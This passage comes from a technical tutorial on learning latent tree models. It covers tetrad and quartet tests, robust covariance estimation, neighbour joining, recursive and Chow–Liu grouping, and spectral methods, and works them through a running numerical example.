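The true correlations of the running example show how much data the test needs. At n = 100, the two false equalities, which set AB × CD equal to one of the other products, have standardised differences of just over 4, so the test will usually reject them. At n = 25, the differences drop to about 1.9, and the test would fail to reject each false equality roughly half the time. If it rejects neither, all three equalities appear to hold, and a learner that accepts any equality the test does not reject will merge h1 and h2 into one hidden variable.

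Wishart's formula assumes Gaussian data. Bollen removed that assumption in 1990 by using fourth moments, and in 1993 he and Ting used a chi-square statistic to test several tetrads at once. Kummerfeld and colleagues still chose Wishart's test because it is simpler to compute and seemed to have more power at realistic sample sizes. They add that it often works well on large non-Gaussian samples.

A joint test should leave out tetrads that follow from the others, because redundant ones make the tetrads' estimated covariance matrix nearly impossible to invert. For a tree whose hidden nodes all have three neighbours, Shiers and colleagues count m(m − 1)/2 − (2m − 3) independent constraints on m observed variables, which gives one for four variables and three for five. They simulated 100 data sets of 60 observations from a five-variable tree with every edge correlation equal to 0.7. A version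 of EM that also searches over trees found the correct tree 68 times, while the tetrad test never rejected it at significance levels below 0.1. The comparison gives the test an advantage, because failing to reject the correct tree is easier than picking it out from the 15 candidates.

Weak correlations cause problems here too. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) shows that the squared standardised difference approaches the usual chi-square distribution if at least one of the four covariances in the tetrad is nonzero. If all four are zero, this approximation fails because a small change in any one of them leaves the difference at zero. The approximation is also poor when all four are close to zero.

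*Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* avoids the problem by estimating the two covariances in each product from different observations. For example, it multiplies the A and C values of one observation by the B and D values of the next, subtracts the corresponding product for the other pairing, and averages over the sample. This loses some precision, but the average is normally distributed in large samples even when the covariances are zero. To test a star, the method takes the largest standardised average over all the tetrads (140 for eight variables) and finds the rejection threshold by simulation.

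In a tetrad test, unlike in most applications, a stricter significance level is the less cautious choice. The equality is both the null hypothesis and the conclusion the analyst hopes to draw, so a stricter level fails to reject more false equalities. Shiers and colleagues tested all 15 trees for five Romance languages on recordings of spoken numbers, and set the level at 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, to allow for the number of tests. More than one tree survived on each of the four phonetic components they examined, and they took the one with the highest p-value as a candidate for further study. With 50 observations from the running example, the false equalities would have standardised differences of 2.8 and 2.9, which are large enough to reject at the 5% level but just short of the 2.94 required at 0.0033.

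### Quartets that contradict each other

A quartet is a group of four observed variables together with its split. The quartets of a true tree are consistent with each other, but separately estimated ones may not be. Suppose the running example has another observed variable, F, attached to h2, and the splits are AB against CD and AB against CF. Then the path from A to B shares no edge with the path from C to D or the path from C to F. The path from D to F uses only edges from those last two paths, so it shares no edge with the path from A to B either. This rules out a split of AD against BF in any tree with the first two splits. A separate test on A, B, D and F could still return AD against BF, particularly if D and F have weak connections to h2.

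With many variables, such conflicts are hard to avoid. Twenty variables form 4,845 groups of four, so an error rate of 1% would produce about 48 wrong quartets. Finding the tree that agrees with as many quartets as possible is NP-hard, according to a 1992 proof by Steel that Choi and colleagues cite. They also report that, on samples, quartet methods are usually much less accurate than neighbour joining, a standard method in evolutionary biology that builds a tree from the whole table of distances. Using as few quartets as possible makes contradictions less likely, but it leaves no extra quartets that could reveal a mistake.

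### Corrupted data

All these error estimates assume that every sample comes from the tree, and a single bad entry can make an estimated distance very wrong. Suppose that in one of 100 samples from the running example, A is 2 and a recording error sets B to −150. The estimated covariance of A and B falls from about 0.72 to −2.3, and the estimated variance of B rises to about 226. The estimated correlation is then −0.15, so the estimated distance between A and B is 1.9 instead of 0.33.

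Zhang and Tan (2021), in *Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables*, guard against such errors with a truncated inner product. They estimate a covariance by multiplying the two columns entry by entry, dropping the n₁ products largest in absolute value, and averaging the rest. Applying the same procedure to a column and itself gives the variance. Each column may contain up to n₁/2 corrupted entries, of any size and in any rows, so at most n₁ of the products for any pair of variables are wrong. In the example, n₁ is 2, and the product of −300 is dropped first. Their version of the distance also covers vectors, using singular values in place of a single correlation, and spectral methods test quartets in a similar way.

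Zhang and Tan prove that, with n₂ = n − n₁ clean samples, the method tolerates a number of corruptions of order

$$n_1 = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_2}}{\log n_2}\right).$$

A rough calculation explains the limit. If a corrupted product survives the truncation, at least one clean product of equal or greater size was dropped instead. Surviving corrupted products are therefore no larger than the largest clean product, which grows only like log n for Gaussian variables. Up to n₁ corrupted products of that size shift the average by about n₁ log n / n, which stays within the ordinary sampling error of 1/√n as long as n₁ is at most about √n / log n.

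The method tolerates only a modest number of bad entries. The limit is √n₂/log n₂ multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Without the constant, this is about 11 for 10,000 clean samples and about 72 for a million, so the tolerable share of bad entries shrinks as the data grow. The analyst must also choose n₁ in advance. If it is too low, an error of any size may remain in the data. If it is too high, the method discards large but genuine products, which biases the estimates of variance and covariance.

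## Building the tree: recursive grouping and Chow–Liu grouping

The distances between observed variables determine a minimal latent tree, but splits estimated separately for many groups of four variables can contradict each other. One way to avoid these contradictions is to build a single tree step by step, adding hidden nodes where the distances imply them. Neighbour joining does this when all the observed variables are at the tips. Choi and colleagues' recursive grouping and Chow–Liu grouping also allow observed variables inside the tree.

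### Neighbour joining

Saitou and Nei published neighbour joining in 1987. At each step, it picks two nodes that appear to share a neighbour, attaches both to a new hidden node, and replaces the pair with that node in the table of distances.

Picking the closest pair would be a mistake. Suppose the edges A–h1, h1–h2 and C–h2 all had a correlation of 0.9, while B–h1 and D–h2 had only 0.5. A and C would then have a correlation of 0.729, against 0.45 for A and B, so the closest pair would not share a parent. Neighbour joining allows for variables that are far from everything by subtracting each one's total distance to the others. With m nodes in the table, it picks the pair with the smallest value of

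$$Q_{ij} = (m-2)\,d_{ij} - \sum_k d_{ik} - \sum_k d_{jk}.$$

In the running example, Q is −3.62 for the pairs AB and CD, and −2.60 for the other four pairs. With four variables, this rule is the same as choosing the smallest of the three sums in the four-point condition, because Q for a pair is minus the total of the two sums that put its members in different pairs. If the algorithm joins A and B first, the distance from h1 to any other node k is ½(d_Ak + d_Bk − d_AB), which gives 0.616 for C and 0.868 for D. Joining the three remaining nodes, h1, C and D, at h2 completes the tree.

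Each join in neighbour joining replaces two nodes with one, so m observed variables always produce m − 2 hidden nodes with three neighbours each. As Zhang and Tan point out, the method never identifies one variable as the parent of another, so they apply it only to binary trees. On a star with four tips, it returns two hidden nodes with an edge of length zero between them. With sampled data, that edge has some small length, and the analyst has to decide whether it is real.

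Zhang and Tan also cite Atteson's guarantee that neighbour joining recovers the correct binary tree if every estimated distance has an error of at most half the length of the shortest edge. The shortest edges of the running example have length 0.105, so every error would have to be at most 0.053, but the standard error of the distance between B and D is 0.26 with 100 samples. The guarantee is conservative, however, because the correct sum is smaller than the other two by 1.022 and each sum contains only two distances. Errors of up to 0.25 in every distance would still give the correct split.

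### Comparing two variables with all the others

Recursive grouping looks at how two variables i and j relate to a third variable k, using the difference

$$\Phi_{ijk} = d_{ik} - d_{jk}.$$

The path to k branches off the path between i and j at some node, and from there the paths from i and j to k are identical. This shared part cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other, so the difference depends only on where k branches off. If i and j are leaves with the same parent, every other variable branches off at that parent, and the difference is the same for every k. If the path between i and j passes through two hidden nodes, at least one observed variable branches off at each, and the difference varies between these variables.

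| Pair | Difference for each remaining variable | Siblings? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.118 (C), −0.118 (D) | yes |
| C, D | −0.251 (A), −0.251 (B) | yes |
| A, C | −0.511 (B), 0.511 (D) | no |
| A, D | −0.762 (B), 0.260 (C) | no |
| B, C | −0.393 (A), 0.629 (D) | no |
| B, D | −0.644 (A), 0.377 (C) | no |

On the path between A and C, for example, B branches off at h1, which is 0.105 from A and 0.616 from C, while D branches off at h2, where these distances are reversed. The two values in each of the last four rows differ by 1.022, twice the length of the edge between h1 and h2.

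The equality for A and B is the tetrad constraint in another form, since d_AC − d_BC = d_AD − d_BD rearranges to d_AC + d_BD = d_AD + d_BC. With more variables, checking that d_Ak − d_Bk is the same for every other variable k tests this constraint on every group of four that contains both A and B.

The same difference can identify a parent among the observed variables. Suppose the data included h1. Every path from A passes through h1, so the difference d_Ak − d_{h1,k} would be 0.105 for B, C and D alike, which is exactly the distance from A to h1. Choi and colleagues prove that the possible outcomes have these meanings:

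- If Φ equals d_ij for every k, then i is a tip and j is its parent. If it equals −d_ij for every k, the roles are reversed.
- If Φ is the same for every k but lies strictly between −d_ij and d_ij, then i and j are tips with the same parent.
- If Φ varies with k, the pair has neither relationship, or a node that would have to be a tip still has other nodes beyond it.

The qualification in the last case matters because the algorithm works from the leaves inwards. If one of two siblings has children of its own, the pair fails the test until the algorithm has processed those children.

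### Adding hidden nodes and repeating

The algorithm keeps a set of active nodes, which at the start contains all the observed variables, and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute Φ for every three active nodes and use it to sort the nodes into families. A family consists of sibling tips, together with their parent if it is among the active nodes.
2. If a family has no parent among the active nodes, add a hidden node and join it to every member.
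3. Keep only the parent of each family in the active set, along with any nodes that have no family yet.
4. Compute the distances from each new hidden node to the other active nodes.
5. If at least three nodes are active, start again. If two remain, join them with an edge and stop. If one remains, stop.

Step 4 needs distances to a variable that never appears in the data, but two equations supply them. For siblings i and j with hidden parent h, the distances d_ih and d_jh add up to d_ij, and their difference is Φ_ijk. Therefore

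$$d_{ih} = \tfrac12\left(d_{ij} + \Phi_{ijk}\right).$$

For A, this gives d(A,h1) = ½(0.329 − 0.118) = 0.105, and exp(−0.105) = 0.9, the correlation used to generate A. The same formula gives distances of 0.223 from B to h1, 0.105 from C to h2, and 0.357 from D to h2.

The distance from a hidden node to any other node follows by subtraction. If l was already active, then d_hl = d_il − d_ih for any child i of h. If both nodes are new, one subtracts at both ends:

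$$d_{h_1h_2} = d_{AC} - d_{Ah_1} - d_{Ch_2} = 0.511.$$

Only h1 and h2 are now active, so the algorithm joins them and stops. It has recovered the whole tree and all five edge strengths in one round.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the repetition with six observed variables, numbered 1 to 6. Only variable 2 is inside the tree, and variable 4 is its child. In the first round, the algorithm identifies that relationship and places 5 and 6 under a new hidden node, h1. Variables 1 and 2 are siblings, but they fail the test because the difference equals the full distance between them when k = 4 and is smaller for every other k. The second round begins with 1, 2, 3 and h1. Without variable 4, 1 and 2 pass the test and receive a hidden parent h2, while 3 and h1 receive a hidden parent h3. Joining h2 to h3 completes the tree.

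When only three nodes are active, each pair has only one k to compare with, so the difference can't vary. The algorithm then either adds one hidden node in the middle or makes one of the three the parent of the others. Both are valid because any three nodes in a tree either lie on a single path or meet at one further node.

With exact distances, recursive grouping recovers every minimal latent tree. With m observed variables, each round computes up to m³ differences. Choi and colleagues bound the total time by a constant times m³ times the tree's diameter, the largest number of edges between any two nodes. The worst case is a hidden Markov model, where only the two ends of the chain have siblings to group, so each round adds only two hidden nodes. With 80 observed variables this takes 39 rounds, and the total time for these models grows like m⁴.

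### Surrogate nodes and the Chow–Liu tree

Chow–Liu grouping avoids most of those rounds by first building the Chow–Liu tree on all the observed variables. For Gaussian variables, higher mutual information means a shorter distance, so this tree is also the minimum spanning tree, the one with the smallest total distance. In the running example, it is the chain B–A–C–D, with edges of length 0.329, 0.722 and 0.462.

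The chain is wrong as a model of the data, but merging each hidden node of the latent tree into an observed node produces exactly this chain. Choi and colleagues call the observed variable closest to a hidden node its surrogate. The surrogate of h1 is A, at a distance of 0.105 compared with 0.223 for B, and the surrogate of h2 is C. Contracting the edge between A and h1 merges them into a single node, which keeps the name A and takes over h1's edges to B and h2. Contracting the edge between C and h2 in the same way leaves B–A–C–D, the spanning tree.

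This works for every minimal latent tree, as long as ties between equally close variables are broken consistently. To see why, remove the edge between h1 and h2, which separates the observed variables into {A, B} and {C, D}. The distance between a variable k on one side and a variable l on the other is

$$d_{kl} = d_{kh_1} + d_{h_1h_2} + d_{h_2l},$$

which is smallest when k and l are the surrogates of h1 and h2. A minimum spanning tree always contains the shortest link between two such groups, so it must join A to C. The same argument applies to any edge whose ends have different surrogates. In addition, all the nodes on the path from a hidden node to its surrogate have that same surrogate, so contraction can proceed one edge at a time without skipping over anything.

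Recovering the latent tree therefore means undoing the contractions. For some trees, the shape of the spanning tree is enough to do this, without using the distances again. Choi and colleagues describe a procedure for these trees called Chow–Liu Blind. It visits each internal node of the spanning tree, connects a new hidden node to that node and all its current neighbours, and removes the old edges between the visited node and those neighbours. The procedure is correct when every observed variable is a tip and every hidden node has one of its own children as its surrogate. The running example meets both conditions. Visiting A attaches A, B and C to a new hidden node, and visiting C then attaches C, D and the first hidden node to a second one.

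In many trees, though, a hidden node has no observed children, so its surrogate must be further away. If all the observed variables are still tips, the blind procedure never adds too many hidden nodes, but it may add too few.

### Grouping around each internal node

Chow–Liu grouping removes those restrictions by using distances to decide how many hidden nodes each neighbourhood needs:

1. Build the minimum spanning tree on the observed variables and list its internal nodes.
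2. Take an internal node and its neighbours in the current tree, and run recursive grouping on that small set alone.
3. Replace the edges around the node with the resulting subtree, and repeat for the next internal node on the list.

With recursive grouping as the local method, the algorithm is known as CLRG. With neighbour joining instead, it is CLNJ.

In the running example, the internal nodes are A and C. The neighbourhood of A is {A, B, C}, and grouping these three adds h1 at distances of 0.105 from A, 0.223 from B and 0.616 from C. In the current tree, A, B and C are connected to h1, and D is still attached to C.

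The neighbourhood of C is now {C, D, h1}, so the algorithm needs the distance from h1 to D. It uses A, the surrogate of h1, and subtracts d(A,h1) from d(A,D) to get 0.868. Grouping the three nodes adds h2 at distances of 0.105 from C, 0.357 from D and 0.511 from h1, which completes the tree.

| Stage | Edges of the current tree |
|---|---|
| Spanning tree | B–A, A–C, C–D |
| After grouping around A | A–h1, B–h1, C–h1, C–D |
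| After grouping around C | A–h1, B–h1, h1–h2, C–h2, D–h2 |

The algorithm does not use the longest distance, between B and D, after it builds the spanning tree. This helps when distances are estimated from samples, because the longest distance is also the least reliable.

A single internal node may be the surrogate of several hidden nodes. In another six-variable example from Choi and colleagues, one observed variable is the surrogate of two hidden nodes, and one local run restores both. Their proof that the algorithm recovers every minimal latent tree relies on the fact that each local run restores exactly the hidden nodes that had been contracted into the variable at its centre.

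For discrete variables with several values, the Chow–Liu tree and the minimum spanning tree may differ, because mutual information and distance can rank pairs differently. The surrogate property holds for the minimum spanning tree, so one builds the starting tree from distances. The structure is still correct, and Choi and colleagues then fit the probabilities with EM.

The time that CLRG needs is of order

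$$m^2\log m + |J|\,\Delta^3,$$

where |J| is the number of internal nodes in the spanning tree and Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any of its nodes has. The first term is for building the spanning tree and the second for the local runs. If the spanning tree is nearly a chain, Δ stays small and the first term dominates, an enormous improvement on m⁴. If it is a star, its one internal node has m − 1 neighbours, and the only local run is recursive grouping on all the variables.

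Choi and colleagues also bound Δ in terms of the latent tree itself:

$$\Delta \le \Delta_T^{\,1+\delta u/l}.$$

Here Δ_T is the largest number of neighbours any node has in the latent tree, u and l are the lengths of the tree's longest and shortest edges, and δ is its effective depth, the largest number of edges from any hidden node to its nearest observed node. The bound is tightest when all edges have similar lengths and no hidden node is far from an observed one. It can be very loose. In the running example, Δ_T = 3, δ = 1 and the edges are between 0.105 and 0.511 long, which gives a bound of about 600, while the true value of Δ is 2.

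### Working with estimated distances

Estimated differences are never exactly constant, so Choi and colleagues make three changes to recursive grouping when the distances come from samples.

One is the cutoff τ on long distances. A variable k takes part in the comparison of i and j only if its estimated distances to both are below τ, and pairs that are themselves further apart than τ are not compared at all. They also replace the test for equality with a tolerance ε. Two nodes belong to the same family if the largest and smallest values of Φ differ by less than ε. An observed variable k is the parent of a family if d_ik + d_kj is within ε of d_ij for every two members i and j. Finally, they average every available estimate of the distance from a child to its new parent:

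$$\hat d_{ih} = \frac{1}{2(|C(h)|-1)}\sum_{j}\Big(\hat d_{ij} + \frac{1}{|K_{ij}|}\sum_{k\in K_{ij}}\hat\Phi_{ijk}\Big),$$

where j runs over the other children of h, |C(h)| is the number of children, and K_ij is the set of variables that pass the cutoff for i and j. They average the distances between hidden nodes over pairs of children in the same way.

Suppose a sample from the running example gives estimated correlations of 0.70 for A and B, 0.66 for C and D, 0.52 for A and C, 0.43 for B and C, 0.33 for A and D, and 0.37 for B and D. The values of Φ now differ by 0.30 for each true pair of siblings and by 0.88 or 1.18 for the other pairs, so any tolerance between 0.31 and 0.87 gives the right families. The estimated correlation between A and h1 would be 0.92 using only C for comparison and 0.79 using only D. Averaging the two distances gives a correlation of 0.85. The estimate for the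 edge between h1 and h2, which averages over all four pairs of children, is 0.60, almost exactly the true value.

If the cutoff τ is too low, the algorithm can group variables that aren't siblings. If τ were 1.0 in the running example, the distance between B and D, 1.09, would be unusable, leaving only C for comparing A and D. With a single value of Φ, the largest and smallest are the same, so A and D would pass the test at any tolerance, and so would B and C. The algorithm would then put all four variables in one family and merge h1 with h2. Larger trees usually have more nearby variables for comparison, but an implementation should check that each pair has at least two.

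It is also difficult to choose ε when there are few samples. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues avoid a fixed tolerance by clustering the nodes with a modified k-means, a standard algorithm that divides items into a given number of groups. They measure dissimilarity by the spread in Φ and choose the number of groups with the silhouette method, which measures how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other group.

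In a last step, the algorithm contracts any edge between a hidden node and another node that is shorter than a threshold, which merges the hidden node into the other. Neighbour joining assumes that observed variables are tips, but this step can place one inside the tree. The experiments use a threshold of −log 0.9, so two such nodes merge if their estimated correlation is above 0.9.

That threshold would be a poor choice for the running example, where A–h1 and C–h2 have correlations of exactly 0.9. In the invented sample, the estimate for C–h2 is 0.945, so the algorithm would merge h2 into C. Merging h1 into A as well would bring back the chain B–A–C–D. The threshold should therefore depend on how strong a genuine edge could be.

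Chow–Liu grouping now builds the spanning tree from estimated distances and uses the modified local methods. Choi and colleagues also describe a regularised version that adds a local subtree only when it improves the BIC score.

The estimated spanning tree can also be wrong. Zhang and Tan measure this risk by a hidden node's contrastive distance, which is the difference between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest observed variables. When this gap is small, it is hard to tell which variable is the surrogate. In the running example, the gap is 0.118 for h1 and 0.251 for h2. Zhang and Tan's result guarantees the correct spanning tree if the error in every estimated distance is within half the smallest gap, or 0.059 in this example. Reducing the standard error of the estimated distance between B and D to that level would take about 2,000 samples.

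However, a wrong spanning tree does not always lead to a wrong latent tree. If sampling error made B–C look shorter than A–C, the starting chain would be A–B–C–D. The neighbourhood of B would still be {A, B, C}, the next one would still be {C, D, h1}, and the result would be the same. Mistakes that separate siblings from each other's neighbourhoods are more serious, because no later step brings them back together.

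### Simulations on three tree shapes

Choi and colleagues compared neighbour joining, recursive grouping, CLRG and CLNJ on data from three known Gaussian trees, each with about 80 observed variables:

- a double star, with 80 observed variables around two hidden nodes
- a hidden Markov model, with 80 observed variables and a chain of 78 hidden nodes
- a 5-complete tree, in which every internal node has five neighbours, with 81 observed variables, including the root, and 25 hidden nodes in two layers

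They drew each edge correlation uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8, used up to 200,000 samples, and averaged the results over 200 runs with different correlations. In this range, no true edge is strong enough to cross the contraction threshold. They report similar results for discrete variables.

Their strictest measure was the share of runs in which a method failed to recover the exact tree, so one misplaced edge counted as a failure. They also measured the error in the number of hidden nodes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated distributions of the observed variables, and the Robinson–Foulds metric, which counts the edge contractions and expansions needed to turn the estimated tree into the true one.

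Recursive grouping was clearly best on the double star, recovering the exact tree in all 200 runs with only 1,000 samples. This tree needs a single round of grouping, followed by one edge between the two hidden nodes, so starting from a spanning tree helps little. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for a given number of Gaussian variables and samples, the Chow–Liu algorithm is least accurate on stars and most accurate on chains.

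A small contrastive distance may be the reason. If each hidden node has 40 children whose correlations with it are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the two strongest correlations will typically differ by about 0.015, a gap of only 0.02 in distance. The spanning tree will often attach siblings to the wrong centre, so the local runs start from neighbourhoods that split siblings up.

On the hidden Markov model the order was reversed, and both forms of Chow–Liu grouping did much better than recursive grouping. The spanning tree is close to a chain, which is easy to estimate, and its internal nodes have few neighbours, so each local run is small. Recursive grouping needs dozens of rounds, and each round computes new distances from earlier estimates. Zhang and Tan show that their bound on the error in these distances worsens with every layer of hidden nodes, while Chow–Liu grouping needs only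 as many rounds as the neighbourhood that takes the most.

Neighbour joining did particularly badly on the hidden Markov model, probably because it sums distances across the whole table. With these edge correlations, the variables at opposite ends of the chain are about 60 units apart on average. Their true correlation is far too small to detect, and even with 200,000 samples, chance alone produces a sample correlation of around 0.002, which would make them appear only about 6 units apart. Choi and colleagues cite a proof by Lacey and Chang that neighbour joining cannot recover such models if the number of samples grows only polynomially. Its restriction to binary trees cannot explain the poor result, because every hidden node in this model has exactly three neighbours.

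The 5-complete tree was the hardest for every method. CLNJ had the smallest divergence and the lowest rate of structural errors, so it was the most likely to recover the exact tree structure. CLRG had the best Robinson–Foulds score, which means its trees were structurally closer to the true tree on average.

Choi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the two layers of hidden nodes, and write that trees with more hidden variables or a larger effective depth are generally harder to recover. Effective depth is one for all three trees, so it cannot explain the differences here. But the five upper hidden nodes of the 5-complete tree all have the root as their only observed neighbour, and every other observed variable is at least two edges away.

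The average running times, in seconds, come from MATLAB implementations and cover all sample sizes.

| Method | Double star | Hidden Markov model | 5-complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CLNJ | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CLRG | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Recursive grouping | 1.43 | 10.16 | 7.91 |

Starting from the spanning tree made recursive grouping about 100 times faster on the hidden Markov model but only twice as fast on the double star, as the formula for CLRG would suggest. Recursive grouping took more than five times as long on the 5-complete tree as on the double star. With exact distances, the two should take about the same time, because recursive grouping would finish the 5-complete tree in three rounds and do almost all the work in the first. Noisy distances probably prevented it from finding whole families at once and forced extra rounds.

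The 2010 preprint gives the same set-up, running times and conclusions as the 2011 journal article, with one difference in the method. In the preprint, Choi and colleagues contract short edges only after neighbour joining and Chow–Liu grouping, whereas in the journal article they do so for every algorithm.

### Choosing a method

In the simulations, recursive grouping did best when a few hidden variables each had many observed children, and CLNJ did best when the tree was long. For a tree with several layers of hidden variables, CLNJ is better if the exact structure matters most, and CLRG is better if a nearly correct tree is good enough. *Consistent and Efficient Reconstruction of Latent Tree Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010), a set of slides on the same experiments, describes Chow–Liu grouping as performing well on all three shapes, which makes it the safer default when nothing is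 known about the tree.

Neighbour joining on its own is hard to recommend unless speed matters or the tree is binary with no long paths. Speed is seldom a strong reason to choose it, because CLNJ's average running time was at most 0.2 seconds in these experiments.

An analyst rarely knows the shape of the latent tree in advance, but the spanning tree is quick to compute and offers a clue. If a few of its nodes have very many neighbours, the latent tree probably resembles a star or double star, and recursive grouping on all the variables is worth trying. If most nodes have two or three neighbours, Chow–Liu grouping should be both faster and more accurate. This check is inferred from the explanation of the simulation results, and the experiments did not test it. Sampling error can also spread the children of one hidden node over several centres, so when the spanning tree is ambiguous, it is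 sensible to run both methods and compare the results on held-out data.

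## Spectral and tensor methods

Recursive grouping and neighbour joining use a single distance for each pair of variables. That is enough for Gaussian variables, where one correlation describes all the dependence between a pair, and for discrete variables that all have the same number of values. Many data sets fit neither case. For example, an observed variable may be a vector of measurements, or a DNA letter with four possible values that depends on a hidden variable with only two. Spectral methods keep a whole matrix for each pair and summarise it by its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix.

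### The spectral quartet test

Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2011), in *Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure*, extended the comparison of four variables to vectors. A discrete variable with d values becomes a vector of d entries, with a one in the position of its current value and zeros elsewhere. Hidden variables are vectors with k entries. The main assumption is that the average of each variable is a linear function of its parent, for example

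$$E[A \mid h_1] = C_A h_1,$$

where C_A is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Discrete variables always satisfy this, because column r of C_A is simply the distribution of A when h1 is in state r. Linear Gaussian models and mixtures of Gaussians satisfy it too.

For each pair of observed variables, the data supply an estimate of the second-moment matrix, such as Σ_AC = E[AC^T]. For discrete variables, this is the table of joint probabilities. If the four variables have the same tree as the running example, then

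$$\Sigma_{AB} = C_A\,E[h_1h_1^T]\,C_B^T, \qquad \Sigma_{AC} = C_A\,E[h_1h_2^T]\,C_C^T.$$

These matrices have rank k at most. When d is larger than k, their determinants are zero, and the discrete distance of the earlier sections becomes infinite. Anandkumar and colleagues therefore replace the determinant with the product of the k largest singular values, which we can write det_k. Each of the matrices C_A, C_B, C_C and C_D contributes one factor to every way of pairing the variables, so these factors cancel in a ratio:

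$$\frac{\det_k(\Sigma_{AC})\,\det_k(\Sigma_{BD})}{\det_k(\Sigma_{AB})\,\det_k(\Sigma_{CD})} = \frac{\det(E[h_1h_2^T])^2}{\det(E[h_1h_1^T])\,\det(E[h_2h_2^T])} \le 1.$$

Pairing AD with BC gives the same ratio. With k = 1, this equality is the tetrad constraint, and the ratio in the running example is 0.36, as before.

The result requires rank k for every matrix C, for the matrices that link hidden variables to each other, and for the second-moment matrix of every hidden variable. The ratio must also be below one, which rules out perfectly dependent hidden variables, as any minimal tree does.

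On samples, the test subtracts a margin Δ from each singular value on one side of the comparison and adds it to each singular value on the other. It returns the split AB against CD only if the lowest plausible product for that split exceeds the highest plausible product for another split. If no split passes, it abstains. One such comparison is enough because the two wrong splits have equal true products, so only the correct split's product can be strictly larger than another's.

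With the exact correlations of the running example and a margin of 0.10, the lower product, 0.62 × 0.53 = 0.329, exceeds the upper product for AC and BD, 0.586 × 0.436 = 0.255, so the test returns the correct split. It abstains when the margin is above about 0.13, for example at 0.15. The general guarantee requires a margin below 0.028 because it has to allow for sampling error in the singular values.

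An abstention alone does not affect the tree. When there are too few data to reject a false equality, the significance test for tetrads can merge h1 and h2, whereas the spectral test abstains. The spectral test also never returns a star, because no split of a star is correct.

Spectral recursive grouping builds a tree from these tests. It starts with each observed variable as a separate subtree and repeats three steps:

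1. Find the pairs of subtrees that the quartet tests allow it to merge.
2. Among them, choose the pair that contains the most strongly dependent observed variables, one in each subtree, as measured by the k-th singular value.
3. Use further tests to decide whether the two roots are siblings or parent and child, and join them accordingly.

If no pair qualifies while several subtrees remain, the algorithm reports failure. The tests use only observed variables, so the algorithm never estimates a distance to a hidden node, unlike ordinary recursive grouping, which does so in every round. It also gives priority to strong dependence over weak, for the same reason that other methods give priority to short distances. The analyst has to supply k and the margin.

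### Spectral neighbour joining

The quartet test applies singular values to one pair of variables at a time. Jaffe, Amsel and colleagues (2020), in *Spectral neighbor joining for reconstruction of latent tree models*, apply them to a table of all the pairs. They convert each distance d back into an affinity, exp(−d). These affinities multiply along a path. For Gaussian variables, the affinity is the absolute correlation.

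If a single edge separates a group of tips from all the others, every path from the group to the rest crosses that edge. The affinity between a tip i inside the group and a tip j outside it is therefore the product of a number that depends only on i and one that depends only on j. This means the block of affinities between the group and the rest has rank one, so its second singular value is zero. Jaffe and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the block has rank one, a single edge separates the group from the rest.

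In the running example, the block between {A, B} and {C, D} is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.486 & 0.378 \\ 0.432 & 0.336 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is 0.486 × 0.336 − 0.378 × 0.432 = 0, which is the tetrad constraint again. The table also shows the second singular values for the previous section's invented sample, whose estimated correlations differed from the true ones by up to 0.05.

| Group | Second singular value, true correlations | Second singular value, invented sample |
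|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0.06 |
| A, C | 0.268 | 0.30 |
| A, D | 0.266 | 0.24 |

The algorithm follows the outline of neighbour joining. It starts with each variable in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the smallest second singular value, until three groups remain. If the merges so far are correct, the block for any two groups has rank at most two, so the third and later singular values are only noise, and the criterion does not use them.

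This criterion also handles quartets that contradict each other. Its square is proportional to the sum of the squared tetrad differences over all quartets with two variables in the proposed group and two outside it. A single misleading quartet therefore has little influence, and a standard matrix computation replaces the search through all the quartets. Jaffe and colleagues also tried using the largest tetrad difference instead of the sum, which was about as accurate in their simulations but much slower.

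Affinities have another advantage over distances. The error of an estimated distance grows exponentially with its length, whereas a small absolute error in a tiny affinity has little effect on the block. In a caterpillar tree, the hidden nodes form a chain. If such a tree has 512 tips and an affinity of 0.85 on each edge, the affinity between its two ends is about 10⁻³⁶, and Atteson's guarantee for neighbour joining would require an estimate of that affinity accurate to about the same size. The guarantee for spectral neighbour joining limits the largest singular value of the whole error matrix to 0.085, whatever the number of tips. That limit gets harder to meet as the matrix grows, and both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the comparison only suggests where the spectral method should do better.

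Jaffe and colleagues tested spectral neighbour joining on simulated four-letter data from the Jukes–Cantor model, in which all changes of letter are equally likely, and measured errors by the Robinson–Foulds distance. On caterpillar trees with 512 tips, it was far more accurate than neighbour joining. Its advantage was smaller on perfectly balanced binary trees and grew when the edges were weaker. In a separate test on a random tree with 512 tips and 500 samples, the second singular value completely separated sibling pairs from other pairs, while the values of Q used by neighbour joining overlapped for the two groups.

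With 128 tips, the comparison could also include recursive grouping, the slowest of the three methods. It was the least accurate on balanced trees. On caterpillar trees with weaker edges, it beat neighbour joining but not the spectral method. On trees from the coalescent, a standard random model of ancestry, the spectral method did slightly better than neighbour joining when edges were strong and about as well when they were weak.

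Many of these results are averages over only five simulated trees, and the comparison leaves out Chow–Liu grouping, which performed best on chains in Choi and colleagues' simulations. It remains unclear whether Chow–Liu grouping or spectral neighbour joining is better on long trees. Spectral neighbour joining also assumes that every observed variable is a tip and every hidden node has three neighbours.

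### Splitting from the top down

For thousands of variables, one can split the problem before building any part of the tree. Aizenbud, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Top-Down Recovery of Latent Tree Models*, treat the observed variables as the nodes of a graph in which every two nodes have an edge weighted by their affinity S_ij. They then look for the vector v of length one, with entries that sum to zero, that minimises

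$$\sum_{i<j} S_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

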